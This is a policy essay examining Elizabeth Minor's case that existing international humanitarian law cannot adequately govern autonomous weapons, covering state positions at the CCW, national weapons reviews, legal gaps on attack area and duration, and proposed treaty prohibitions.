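# Elizabeth Minor's case that existing international law is not enough for autonomous weapons

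## Autonomous weapons and the states that say existing law is enough

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, without a person choosing the specific target, time or place. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013 and still disagree on whether the existing law of armed conflict can govern them. The United States and Russia say it can. India takes the milder position that a treaty would be premature. Elizabeth Minor has argued since 2016 that existing law is not enough.

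Minor is an adviser at Article 36, a British non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. It is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether its use would break international law. She also sits on the steering group of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. She and the governments she responds to both write as advocates.

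### From sensor to strike

In *Laws for LAWS*, Minor (2023) describes autonomous weapons as systems that use sensors to gather information about their surroundings, calculate whether it matches a target profile, and apply force if it does. A target profile is an encoded pattern, such as a heat shape, a radar signature or an object of a certain weight.

Ships have carried weapons of this kind for a long time. One example in Perrin's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025) is the American Phalanx gun, which automatically detects, tracks and fires on incoming anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft. The crew decides to switch it on, but nobody selects the individual targets. Missile-defence systems endanger civilians who fall within their target profiles, and Minor notes that militaries try to reduce this danger by limiting when and where they run the systems.

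An anti-personnel landmine works on the same principle with hardly any limits, since its target profile is little more than a weight and it stays active indefinitely. Minor's concern therefore covers simple weapons as well as sophisticated ones. She holds that human control becomes harder as the delay between the human decision and the strike grows, as the area becomes larger and more complex, and as the target profile becomes broader or more intricate. Artificial intelligence matters to her because it could increase all of these, for instance in loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to hit.

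It is uncertain how far armies already use the newer systems in this way. Perrin cites a UN panel's finding that forces affiliated with the Libyan government used Turkish Kargu-2 drones to attack militias autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. Minor (2025) wrote in *Code and Conflict* that, based on public information, humans had so far kept direct control of target selection and firing in drones advertised as having autonomous features.

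### The rules and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules carry most of the argument:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
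- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

Perrin words these rules as things the weapon must be able to do, but strictly speaking they bind states and people. Much of the later dispute depends on that difference.

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1981. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes it as a framework that applies two general prohibitions, on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, to particular weapons through separate protocols. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed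 in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss them in detail. In 2019 the Group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to all weapons systems, autonomous ones included, and that humans remain responsible for decisions because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The Group could not agree on whether a treaty should follow. Its current mandate runs to the end of 2026.

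The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. Minor calls this an effective veto and says Russia has used it most on this subject. In 2022 the Group's chair drafted a report that reflected broad support for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons systems and regulate the rest. The parties did not adopt the draft or acknowledge the approach in their final report that year.

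### The American case

The United States gives the fullest statement of the view that existing law is enough in its reply published in the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report that collects the views of governments and other bodies. It argues that international humanitarian law (IHL) "already provides the applicable framework" of prohibitions and restrictions. It says that nothing in IHL forbids a weapon from selecting and engaging a target, and that states have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy", including the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The US adds that when these features make a strike more precise, they serve one of the law's purposes by reducing civilian deaths.

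States that consider existing law sufficient say it already prohibits them from using weapons that are by nature incapable of lawful use, and allows them to use any others, provided that the people using them respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. On this view, a combatant may rely on a machine to identify or engage targets, but only in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and with due diligence. The US and six allies have set out these rules in "draft articles", along with measures for the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons.

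The US also rejects the term "meaningful human control". Treaty supporters use it to mean that a person understands a weapon well enough, and that limits on where and how long it operates are tight enough, for that person to make the legal judgements about its use. The US instead asks whether the weapon does what commanders and operators intend. It holds that no single level of human judgement suits every situation, and expects computers to do some tasks better than people.

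The precedent of air defence is the strongest part of the case that existing law is enough. Aegis and Patriot show that a person can lawfully use a weapon that picks its own targets, but mostly against missiles and aircraft and, if Minor is right about how militaries manage missile defence, under tight limits on time and place. The precedent doesn't establish whether existing law requires such limits for every autonomous weapon or merely permits a careful commander to adopt them.

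The United States separately argues that treaty negotiations would be premature. In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, so a negotiation would probably fail. It said the Group should first clarify what IHL requires of these weapons, and that supporters of a treaty should back this intermediate step because any responsible treaty would need it anyway. This is a reasonable argument about what to do first, but it does not show that existing law is sufficient. A government could accept it and still want a treaty eventually.

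### Russia and India

Russia goes further, saying in its own 2024 submission that it sees no "convincing reasons" for immediate restrictions or for adapting IHL to autonomous weapons, and that even talks on "rules of behaviour" are premature. It says existing law already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate use and attacks on civilians, and leaves the decision on whether and how to use the weapon with the person who plans the operation. In Russia's view, states can address their concerns through "faithful implementation" of the current rules. Like the US, Russia expects machines to help, arguing that they do not make mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state and could reduce unintended strikes on civilians.

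Russia accepts that human control is an important constraint, so long as each state chooses its form. The methods it lists include limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. The American-led working paper of 2022 contained nearly the same list, and so did the Group's agreed conclusions of 2023. Governments on opposite sides of the treaty question thus have fairly similar ideas of careful use, but they disagree about whether anyone else may require it of them.

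India's position is the least clear. In its reply to the UN Secretary-General, India wrote that military use of these technologies must comply with IHL, that the technologies could improve compliance, and that states should not stigmatise them. It wanted further work to build on the Group's existing conclusions, and it opposed "parallel sets of rules" made elsewhere because states face different security conditions. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the Group, adds that IHL applies fully to past, present and future weapons. In that paper, India supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, regulations for the rest that each state would implement nationally, and voluntary best practices.

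That prohibition would change little, because using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL already breaks IHL. India's definitions narrow it further, to weapons that are lethal in both design and effect and that operate with no human involved in, or supervising, the identification, selection and engagement of the target. In its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), India also asked for a section on reducing risks to use the weaker wording "states are encouraged to" in place of "should".

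India, however, does not say that existing law is complete. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), its ambassador said that India favours legally binding arms control instruments in principle, but that much more work is needed before negotiating one on autonomous weapons. In the meantime, India could support a political instrument based on the guiding principles. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the country as "on the fence".

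India's votes support this. Each autumn since 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The resolutions call for reports, consultations and further work, but do not regulate the weapons. India was one of five states to vote against the first, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India (2024) abstained on the second, objecting that parallel processes duplicated the CCW's work. India (2025) voted for the third, thanking the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeating that the CCW was the right forum. Russia, by contrast, voted against the resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

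### Three different claims

All sides, including supporters of a treaty, agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. This does not mean that IHL is enough, but official papers often move from the first claim to the second without justifying the step. States offer at least three different arguments for why it is enough, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

The boldest claim is that existing law is complete, so its general rules, applied in good faith, already settle what people may and may not do with these weapons. Russia comes closest to saying this outright, and the United States leans the same way in the opening of its reply. To rebut the claim, a critic has to find a question that matters for civilians and that the rules leave open, or a harm that they don't cover. Minor's list of such gaps dates mainly from 2023.

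A more modest version of the argument holds that existing law is enough if states properly carry out the national weapons reviews required by article 36 of Additional Protocol I, because unlawful weapons would then never reach the battlefield. Russia also relies on this argument. It describes reviews as well regulated at national level and sees no need for a common mechanism, but in the same passage of its submission it concedes that the treaty neither says how to conduct a review nor obliges a state to publish the result. Russia considers it proper to leave these matters to each state. Minor had criticized reliance on reviews as early as 2016.

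The third version is that states can supplement the law with voluntary commitments. Examples include American good practices, the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and India's voluntary safeguards. Even Russia would accept a voluntary exchange of experience on reviews. States that take this position concede the most, because they accept that general rules need to be spelled out for a new kind of weapon. The remaining disagreement is over whether the detailed rules should be binding, which depends less on the content of IHL than on how governments behave when nobody can enforce their promises.

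### Where Minor places each state

In February 2023 Minor sorted states first by the substance of their policies. She saw a broad range of countries converging on a combination of prohibitions and positive obligations, and on a link between human control and compliance with the law. She placed the US within this convergence because of the 2022 working paper it wrote with the UK and four other allies. She also noted that the US, the UK and others had explicitly rejected negotiating a treaty. India, Israel and Russia were "more outside" the convergence, and opposed any specific response beyond further discussion in the CCW.

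By May 2025, Minor was grouping states by a different test, whether they supported legal regulation. She now named India, Israel, Russia and the United States together as examples of a small minority that did not. A middle group, including France, Germany, Japan and the UK, broadly backed the two-tier approach but was divided on whether it should take legal form. More than 120 states wanted a binding instrument.

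The US moved from one camp to the other partly because the test changed, since it already opposed a treaty in 2023. But Minor also counts it with Russia among governments whose positions are "very fixed", and expects neither to accept any kind of international regulation soon, given the "ongoing geopolitical reorientation". She cites no American document that abandons the earlier policy, and as late as May 2024 the US was telling the UN Secretary-General that its draft articles followed the two-tier approach. The US used that phrase to describe existing law, while many of the treaty's supporters mean new law, so the convergence Minor described in 2023 was always weaker than the shared language suggested.

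India fits the 2025 list least well. In the same month that Minor published it, India submitted the working paper that endorsed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. This is the two-tier structure in outline, even if it would add little to existing law. Six months later India voted for the General Assembly resolution, which, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Minor was right that India did not support a treaty at the time. But India objected to starting negotiations too early and outside the CCW, and showing that IHL has gaps does not answer that objection.

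## 2016: why national weapons reviews cannot settle the matter

By 2015 several governments in the CCW were presenting national weapons reviews as a response to autonomous weapons. Minor answered them in a briefing paper in April 2016.

### What a review involves

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". "Means" are equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that picks out targets for people to approve. A "method" is the general way forces use a weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones.

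The provision binds only parties to the Protocol. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counts 174 parties and lists 22 states outside it, including the United States, Israel, India and Turkey. The US and Israel review their weapons anyway, but the US does so as policy and denies that customary law requires it.

Each state chooses its own review procedure, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes the British one. The reviewers are serving military lawyers based at a defence think tank that is independent of the navy, army and air force chains of command. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished equipment enters service. One lawyer follows the project and collects the trial data, including live-firing results and computer modelling. The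 procurement team checks the lawyer's draft for technical mistakes, and a second lawyer must also sign the advice. If troops need a weapon urgently, the lawyers can advise orally first and in writing later.

A reviewer first asks whether the equipment is a new weapon, means or method. Chengeta, in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36*, found even this step uncertain for fully autonomous systems, because the Protocol does not define a weapon. The reviewer then looks for a specific rule that prohibits or restricts the weapon, such as a treaty ban, and after that for a general one, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

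A weapons review can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could set conditions on its use, which the armed forces would then write into their operating procedures.

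States usually classify their weapons reviews, so few outsiders see the results, and no international body checks them. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that other parties to the Protocol may ask about a state's review procedures. That does not entitle them to see the reviewers' conclusions.

### Why states proposed better reviews

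States that raised reviews in 2015 argued that every new weapon must comply with existing law, so a state developing an autonomous weapon must review it. Some called wider use of reviews a necessary step while there was no international agreement. Several wanted states to compare procedures and work towards common standards. The UK called reviews a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing", and that autumn it brought fourteen states together to share their practice. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, held a similar seminar with German funding. At the CCW meeting of April 2016, Israel called reviews the "best instrument" a government has for keeping unlawful weapons out of its arsenal.

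The proposal was attractive partly because the duty to review weapons already existed, so nobody had to negotiate it, and because reviews take place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. It also suited governments that did not want others to judge their weapons, since each government would keep the evidence and make the decision itself.

### Minor's objections

In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Minor (2016) welcomed better reviews but argued that they could not deal with autonomous weapons without international rules. She wrote the paper for delegates at the same April meeting. The summary on her organisation's website carries her byline, but the full paper names only Article 36 (2016).

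Minor first pointed out that only a small minority of states were known to review their weapons, fewer than thirty by Article 36's count, and that nobody knew whether these included every state that might develop or buy autonomous weapons. Other counts are lower. The ICRC knew of nine such states in 2006, and Jevglevskaja later found at least twenty. In 2026 Buchan gave "fewer than 20", but took the figure from a 2019 article. All these counts depend on what governments choose to disclose, so they cannot show whether reviews are becoming more common.

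The total also matters less than which states are in it. Jevglevskaja's twenty include the US, Russia, Israel, the UK, France and Germany, so low take-up is a weak objection to how those states defend existing law. It is a better objection for other producers and buyers. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 drone is made, is outside the Protocol, and neither Turkey nor China is among the twenty.

Minor's point about inconsistency is stronger, because it would hold even if every state conducted reviews. Some reviewers consider human rights law or likely changes in the law, and others do not. Article 36 added that reviewers often check a weapon only against explicit bans, and that there was little evidence of reviews ever having stopped a problematic weapon. Secrecy weakens this last point, since lawyers might have rejected a weapon early without any public record. But the UK itself concedes that states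 interpret the same obligations differently, which is partly why it reviews weapons that another country has already approved.

Two states could carefully review the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two parties to Additional Protocol I are considering a loitering munition that can circle for six hours and dives on anything that matches the heat shape of an armoured vehicle. Both have the same test results and plan to use it against armoured columns outside towns. Reviewers in the first state find no treaty that bans it, note that it rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, and approve it, leaving the commander who launches it to judge proportionality. Reviewers in the second state reject it because they think no commander can judge proportionality for a strike that may come six hours later, when refugees may be sheltering beside the tank. Both states have done what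 article 36 of the Protocol requires. They disagree about how much a person must know when the weapon strikes, which article 36 does not specify.

A treaty would remove this disagreement only if its wording were specific enough. The same reviewers could disagree just as easily about what "meaningful human control" means, but they would have little room to disagree about a one-hour limit on flight time.

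Minor also objected that reviews examine one weapon at a time, while her concern was a general shift in human control over the use of force. Article 36 feared that each approval would set a precedent for the next, until states had accepted weapons they would have refused if they had considered the whole development at once. Governments may also consult lawyers only after deciding to buy a weapon, when the policy is already settled.

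The legal duty covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so it is wider than this objection suggests. British lawyers also review targeting software and, in some cases, new uses of old equipment. But according to Buchan, the US reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Even the most thorough review of methods covers only the forces of the country that conducts it.

Ethical and political objections fall outside a review. Buchan, who thinks well of reviews, agrees that article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires neither an ethical nor a policy assessment. Some lawyers would include ethics through the Martens clause, which says that people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Buchan replies that states do not treat the clause as a separate test. If he is right, a reviewer who believes that machines should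 never choose whom to kill has no legal ground for rejecting a machine that does so accurately. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja point out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that governments can take ethical advice alongside the legal review, but governments don't have to follow it.

Minor's last objection was that only states thinking of acquiring autonomous weapons would review them, although the effects would reach people everywhere and other governments would have no formal way to object. Article 36 considered it inappropriate to leave such decisions to small teams made up mostly of lawyers. It recalled that states had created the CCW because the Protocol's general provisions were too broad to deal with particular weapons.

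The history also helps the other side. Goussac and Liivoja note that some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons when the Protocol was being drafted, but the idea did not win broad support. States could only agree on national reviews, and a treaty on autonomous weapons has to overcome some of the same reluctance.

### The reforms she supported

Minor wanted the CCW to discuss reviews as a separate topic covering all weapons. Her list of possible reforms came from a project by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and Article 36 that looked at how the EU and the UK regulate police weapons, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. She wrote that reviews could draw on several disciplines, consider effects on human health, and have several phases. They could continue automatically after approval, and new evidence of harm could trigger a new review. She also suggested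 publishing some results or procedures, having independent bodies enforce compliance, and making clear which politicians are accountable for the outcome.

Minor opposed treating better reviews as a first step on autonomous weapons. The organisation Article 36 warned that improving reviews would take a long time and divert resources from reaching an agreement. Letting development continue until a state chose to hold a review also implied that the weapons were inevitable. The organisation wanted states to prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks.

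### How the argument has aged

If few states conduct reviews, one response is to help more of them do so. Minor argued in 2016 that an international agreement would be more direct and more effective. Nine years after that prediction, states in the CCW had still not opened treaty negotiations, though work on reviews had continued. Australia convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts at the Geneva meeting described how their countries review these weapons. Blanchard and Goussac warn that the wider debate can falsely look like a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one. Minor's paper has some of this problem, because states could have improved their reviews and negotiated at the same time.

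Even under a treaty, officials in each country would have to review new weapons against its rules. This is a weak objection to Minor's case. Her organisation makes a similar point in its paper, that agreed rules would help reviewers know what is already illegal.

The best defence of reviews is that they can impose real limits now. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a properly conducted review can block an inherently unlawful system, or restrict one that in some circumstances cannot comply with IHL predictably and reliably. Buchan suggests that a review might limit a system to defensive use, limit it to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. Treaty supporters want similar limits. A national reviewer can also see classified test data that a government would be unlikely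 to show to foreigners. But Sanders and Copeland acknowledge that few states conduct reviews and that no standard method exists, so their defence describes what reviews could do more than what they are known to have done.

Weapons reviews are harder when a system can change after approval. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the ICRC says that states should review a modified weapon again, the UK does so after any change in use or capability, and American policy requires a review of all new or modified weapons. But developers may update or retrain an AI system throughout its service life, and lawyers disagree about which changes count. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, for example when software that defends a network gains the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks. Australia intends to review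 autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the duty should apply again whenever an update, retraining or learning in the field changes how the system behaves. The same retrained target-recognition model could therefore need a new review in one country and not in another. Minor's paper hardly discussed software updates, but they strengthen her point about inconsistency.

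A repeat review may not settle much either. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may not hold in places its training data did not cover. Buchan adds that an enemy could alter a school bus's appearance so that a system misidentifies it as a military vehicle. The companies that build these systems also hold much of the information a reviewer needs, and may not want to share it.

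Goussac and Liivoja, who have worked on a guide to good practice in reviews, come close to Minor's conclusion in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026). They call reviews "essential", both as a legal requirement and as the main way for a state to show that it can use its military AI lawfully, but also "insufficient". A national review applies existing standards, but it cannot create new ones or bring states to a common reading of the old ones. It therefore cannot decide for all states how much human involvement the law should require. Because Goussac and Liivoja want reviews to succeed, their view supports Minor's case better than another campaigner's agreement would.

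A government that considers IHL complete could reply that the general rules already determine how much human control an attack needs, so one of the two reviewers of the loitering munition must have made a mistake. States could correct such mistakes by comparing the results of their reviews, though at present they mostly compare procedures. This reply fails if the rules do not determine how much control is needed. Article 36 asserted in 2016 that international law had no clear rule on the type or level of human control, but it did not go through IHL rule by rule to show this.

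## 2023: what Minor says existing humanitarian law leaves open

In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked whether international humanitarian law was sufficient for autonomous weapons. Minor replied in April, in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, that it was not. Her answer, about a page long, names the gaps that her organisation had said existed in 2016 but had not specified.

### Minor's answer to the Lords

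Minor starts from a premise that governments on all sides accept, that weapons are tools and people must apply the law to their use. A soldier who fires at a chosen vehicle knows what the shot should hit and roughly when and where, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack earlier and with less information. Minor argues that as the area, duration or target profile expands, people make legal decisions on "more and more diluted understandings" of where, when and to what the weapon will apply force. A profile also covers more than its designers intend, since a heat shape meant for tanks may match some tractors.

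Minor argues that international humanitarian law gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how much ground it may cover, and that it does not address the harm to human dignity when weapons process people as data. She adds that states have not agreed on how to uphold the law when they use autonomous weapons, and that it becomes harder to hold anyone to account as human judgement weakens.

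### Two searches compared

An invented example, not Minor's, illustrates the point about area and time. A commander has a loitering munition that dives on anything matching the heat shape of a tank. It could search 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes or 100 square kilometres for 12 hours. The second search covers 100 times the area for 72 times as long, so its area multiplied by its duration is 7,200 times as large.

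Before the short search, the commander can study fresh drone footage of the whole square. If it shows two tanks, an empty barn and no tractors, they can estimate fairly well what the munition will hit and who might be nearby. Some doubt remains, because a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in 10 minutes. The commander therefore also needs to know about the roads leading in.

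In 12 hours the same vehicle could cover 360 kilometres. A commander can learn little from footage taken at dawn about the fields at dusk, when farmers may have brought in tractors, refugees may have stopped beside a tank, or the tank's crew may have climbed out to surrender. The commander knows what kind of object would trigger the munition, but not which particular object would do so or what would be around it.

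Area multiplied by time does not measure danger directly. A hundred square kilometres of empty sea may be easier to judge than one square kilometre of a town. A single numerical limit for every weapon would therefore be crude, and Minor does not ask for one.

A defender of existing law could also point out that the munition's sensors have more recent information than the commander about the tank's shape and position. But a heat profile does not show whether the crew is surrendering, or whether destroying this tank still justifies the danger to a family beside it. Better software might detect the family and hold fire, but it would still be applying a trade-off that someone set hours earlier, before anyone had seen the tank.

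### What the present rules already forbid

Minor is literally right about area and duration, because the general rules on attacks set no distance or time limit. But a commander may not search as widely as they like, because IHL prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets.

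The ICRC wants a treaty, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) provides the best support for this reply. It argues that anyone who activates such a weapon must ensure that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it operates, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC calls using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain "tantamount to blind firing", and considers it already illegal. One of its examples is a system set to attack troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it. On this reading, the 12-hour search is probably unlawful today, unless the commander has good reason to think that neither tractors nor refugees will turn up.

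The ICRC says the rules on precautions may require a commander to use a weapon that lets someone call off the strike, if that is feasible. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. This weakens the protection when the enemy is jamming radio links, because a commander could argue that no such weapon was practicable. Armies also have the most reason to want autonomy in those conditions.

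### When an attack begins

Defenders of existing law can't simply adopt the ICRC's reading, because states disagree about the meaning of "attack", a basic term in it. Most of the relevant rules apply to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. It is clear when an attack with a rifle begins, but an attack with a weapon that searches for 12 hours could begin at launch or when the sensors find a target.

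If an attack begins at launch, the commander must judge every possible strike at that point. If it begins at detection, the legal duties apply when no person is making a decision. The ICRC chooses launch, because only people can make legal assessments and they must do so before the weapon takes over. It adds that the CCW's amended protocol on mines already applies several rules from the moment someone lays the mine.

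It also matters whether several strikes count as one attack or as separate attacks. Suppose a system will probably strike five tanks in 12 hours, and the commander expects one of the strikes to kill civilians beside a tank of little value. That strike may be disproportionate if it counts as a separate attack, but if the whole operation is one attack, the commander can weigh those deaths against the value of all five tanks. The ICRC would allow this only for strikes that belong together, such as strikes on the radars of one air-defence system, within an operation that has defined limits. Ten states, including the UK, emphasise that military advantage must be assessed from the attack as a whole, and the controversy over how to do so is much older than autonomous weapons.

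The first gap Minor identifies is therefore mostly a dispute over how to read the existing rules. The general rules cover a wide search, but states disagree about what the rules must be applied to. This problem is narrower than the one Minor describes, and harder to answer by appealing to good faith, because commanders, like weapons reviewers, can conscientiously read the same rule in different ways.

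### Whether a shared interpretation would do

States could settle a disputed reading of the law without a treaty. In 2022 the UK proposed that the Group of Governmental Experts write a document on how IHL applies to these weapons. As Minor recorded in *Laws for LAWS*, the UK accepted that this work would have to address how much human involvement the law's aims require. Governments that reject a treaty could take part, and states could revise the document as the technology changed. If states agreed on when an attack begins, the document could explain it as clearly as a treaty.

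The UK had also said publicly that it would be unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor welcomed this but asked the government twelve questions about what it meant. For example, she asked whether it would accept a system whose users know what it is supposed to target, but not the physical features it will actually recognise, as can happen with a neural network. She also asked whether anyone should use a system that will target both civilian and military objects where the two are mixed, and whether a person must make the legal judgement close enough to the strike for it to still fit the circumstances.

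Article 36 had published these questions in 2019 and had already sought answers from the British government. They are a good test of the government's position, because a government that considers IHL sufficient should be able to answer them from IHL. Refusing to answer would make that position very hard to check, though it wouldn't prove that the law has no answer, because governments have military reasons to be vague.

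The ICRC does not think interpretation is enough. It says that IHL "does not hold all the answers" and that specific treaty rules would bring clarity and legal certainty. The clarity argument supports a manual almost as well as a treaty. A treaty's advantages over a manual are that it binds the states that join and can prohibit things IHL currently allows.

### The rules Minor wants

Her evidence proposes a treaty with two prohibitions and a set of duties:

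- States would prohibit systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", the same trigger that defines a banned anti-personnel mine.
- They would also prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, cannot sufficiently limit in area or duration, or otherwise cannot use with meaningful human control.
- For all other systems, states would have positive obligations to ensure meaningful human control.

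Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) specifies users' duties. They would have to understand what would trigger the weapon, evaluate the place where they intend to use it, and limit the area and duration of its use enough that they can apply existing law. Missile defences such as Aegis would remain legal, because their operators can understand them, control where and when they run, and use them against weapons instead of people. The American precedents for lawful autonomy are therefore not an argument against this treaty.

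In *New Treaty Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, the legal scholar Laurie Blank (2025) asks who would owe the obligations under a new treaty, how the treaty could define them for a capability that keeps changing, which systems it would cover, and whether it could deal with unforeseen relationships between people and machines.

Article 36's partial answer is to regulate how people make decisions rather than a particular kind of object, since a drone under remote control one day can be part of an autonomous system the next. The treaty could be short and set general duties for users. States would later assess new technologies against those duties, including through weapons reviews.

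This deals fairly well with changing technology, but it leaves much of Minor's first gap open. "Sufficiently" is as open to dispute as "meaningful human control", and a commander couldn't tell from it whether 12 hours is too long. Article 36 itself says that states would still have to evaluate whether a particular machine-learning profile of an enemy tank complied with the rule.

The ICRC proposes that autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. States would also limit the number of strikes. These would be new rules, because IHL currently allows some expected civilian harm, as well as attacks on civilian objects that the enemy has put to military use. The ICRC's limits are more specific than Minor's general duties and would do more to settle the 12-hour search case, but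 states with large weapons programmes would find them harder to accept.

Blank also wants the debate to include the good that autonomous systems could do in war, and Minor's evidence is weak on this. When the Lords committee asked about benefits, she mentioned speed, the ability to operate in contested environments and possible strategic advantage, but did not discuss the American argument that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

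### People as data

Minor told the Lords that autonomous weapons that target people would treat human beings as objects. She calls this digital dehumanisation, in which people are reduced to data that machines use to make decisions that harm them. On this view, even a weapon that identified every enemy soldier correctly would violate their dignity. Biased systems would also discriminate, for instance if a target profile included indicators of race or gender.

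IHL has no rule that prohibits autonomous weapons for violating human dignity. It protects civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, but it lets armies kill other enemy soldiers, including with artillery fired by people who never see them. Human Rights Watch bases the dignity objection on human rights law, where dignity underlies the right to life. A government can reject the objection without misreading IHL, so no manual on IHL could resolve it, and states would have to decide whether they want a new rule.

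Sceptics may ask why it is worse to be killed by a weapon triggered by a sensor match than by a shell. In *Laws for LAWS*, Minor replied that sensing, processing and targeting people as patterns of data is "qualitatively different" from what other weapons do. This states the intuition but gives no reason to someone who doesn't share it.

Minor pointed to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its AI Act, then still a draft, as civilian laws that had begun to protect individuals from harmful automated decisions. She argued that if people need protection when a computer handles their personal data, they need it more when the decision may kill them. The comparison shows that lawmakers see automated decisions as a distinct problem, and the AI Act exempts military systems, so it doesn't fill the gap. But someone refused credit by an automated system can ask for a person to reconsider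 the decision. An enemy soldier has no such claim against a human sniper, so it isn't obvious why the soldier would have one against a machine.

The ICRC also makes a legal argument for the same ban, which may persuade more governments. States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. Canada and the US treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base becomes a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. Unlike the argument from dignity, this one would weaken if machines became much better at interpreting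 such situations.

In 2025 Minor noted that the Group of Governmental Experts had not discussed in detail weapons that target people. Humanitarian organisations have kept raising the issue. In August, JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president wanted a treaty to prohibit both unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), published that month on the ICRC's law and policy blog, proposed prohibiting weapons designed to target people and strictly limiting the rest. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the CCW's November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the same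 ICRC blog on 3 December, calls for states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems. The ICRC has long supported this ban, so these appeals do not show that sceptical governments are changing their minds.

The ban would also leave many people unprotected. It would cover a weapon triggered by a soldier, but not one triggered by a tank with soldiers inside, although they too would die because of a sensor match. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) accepts that the ban could not address every concern on its own.

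### Deaths in Ukraine

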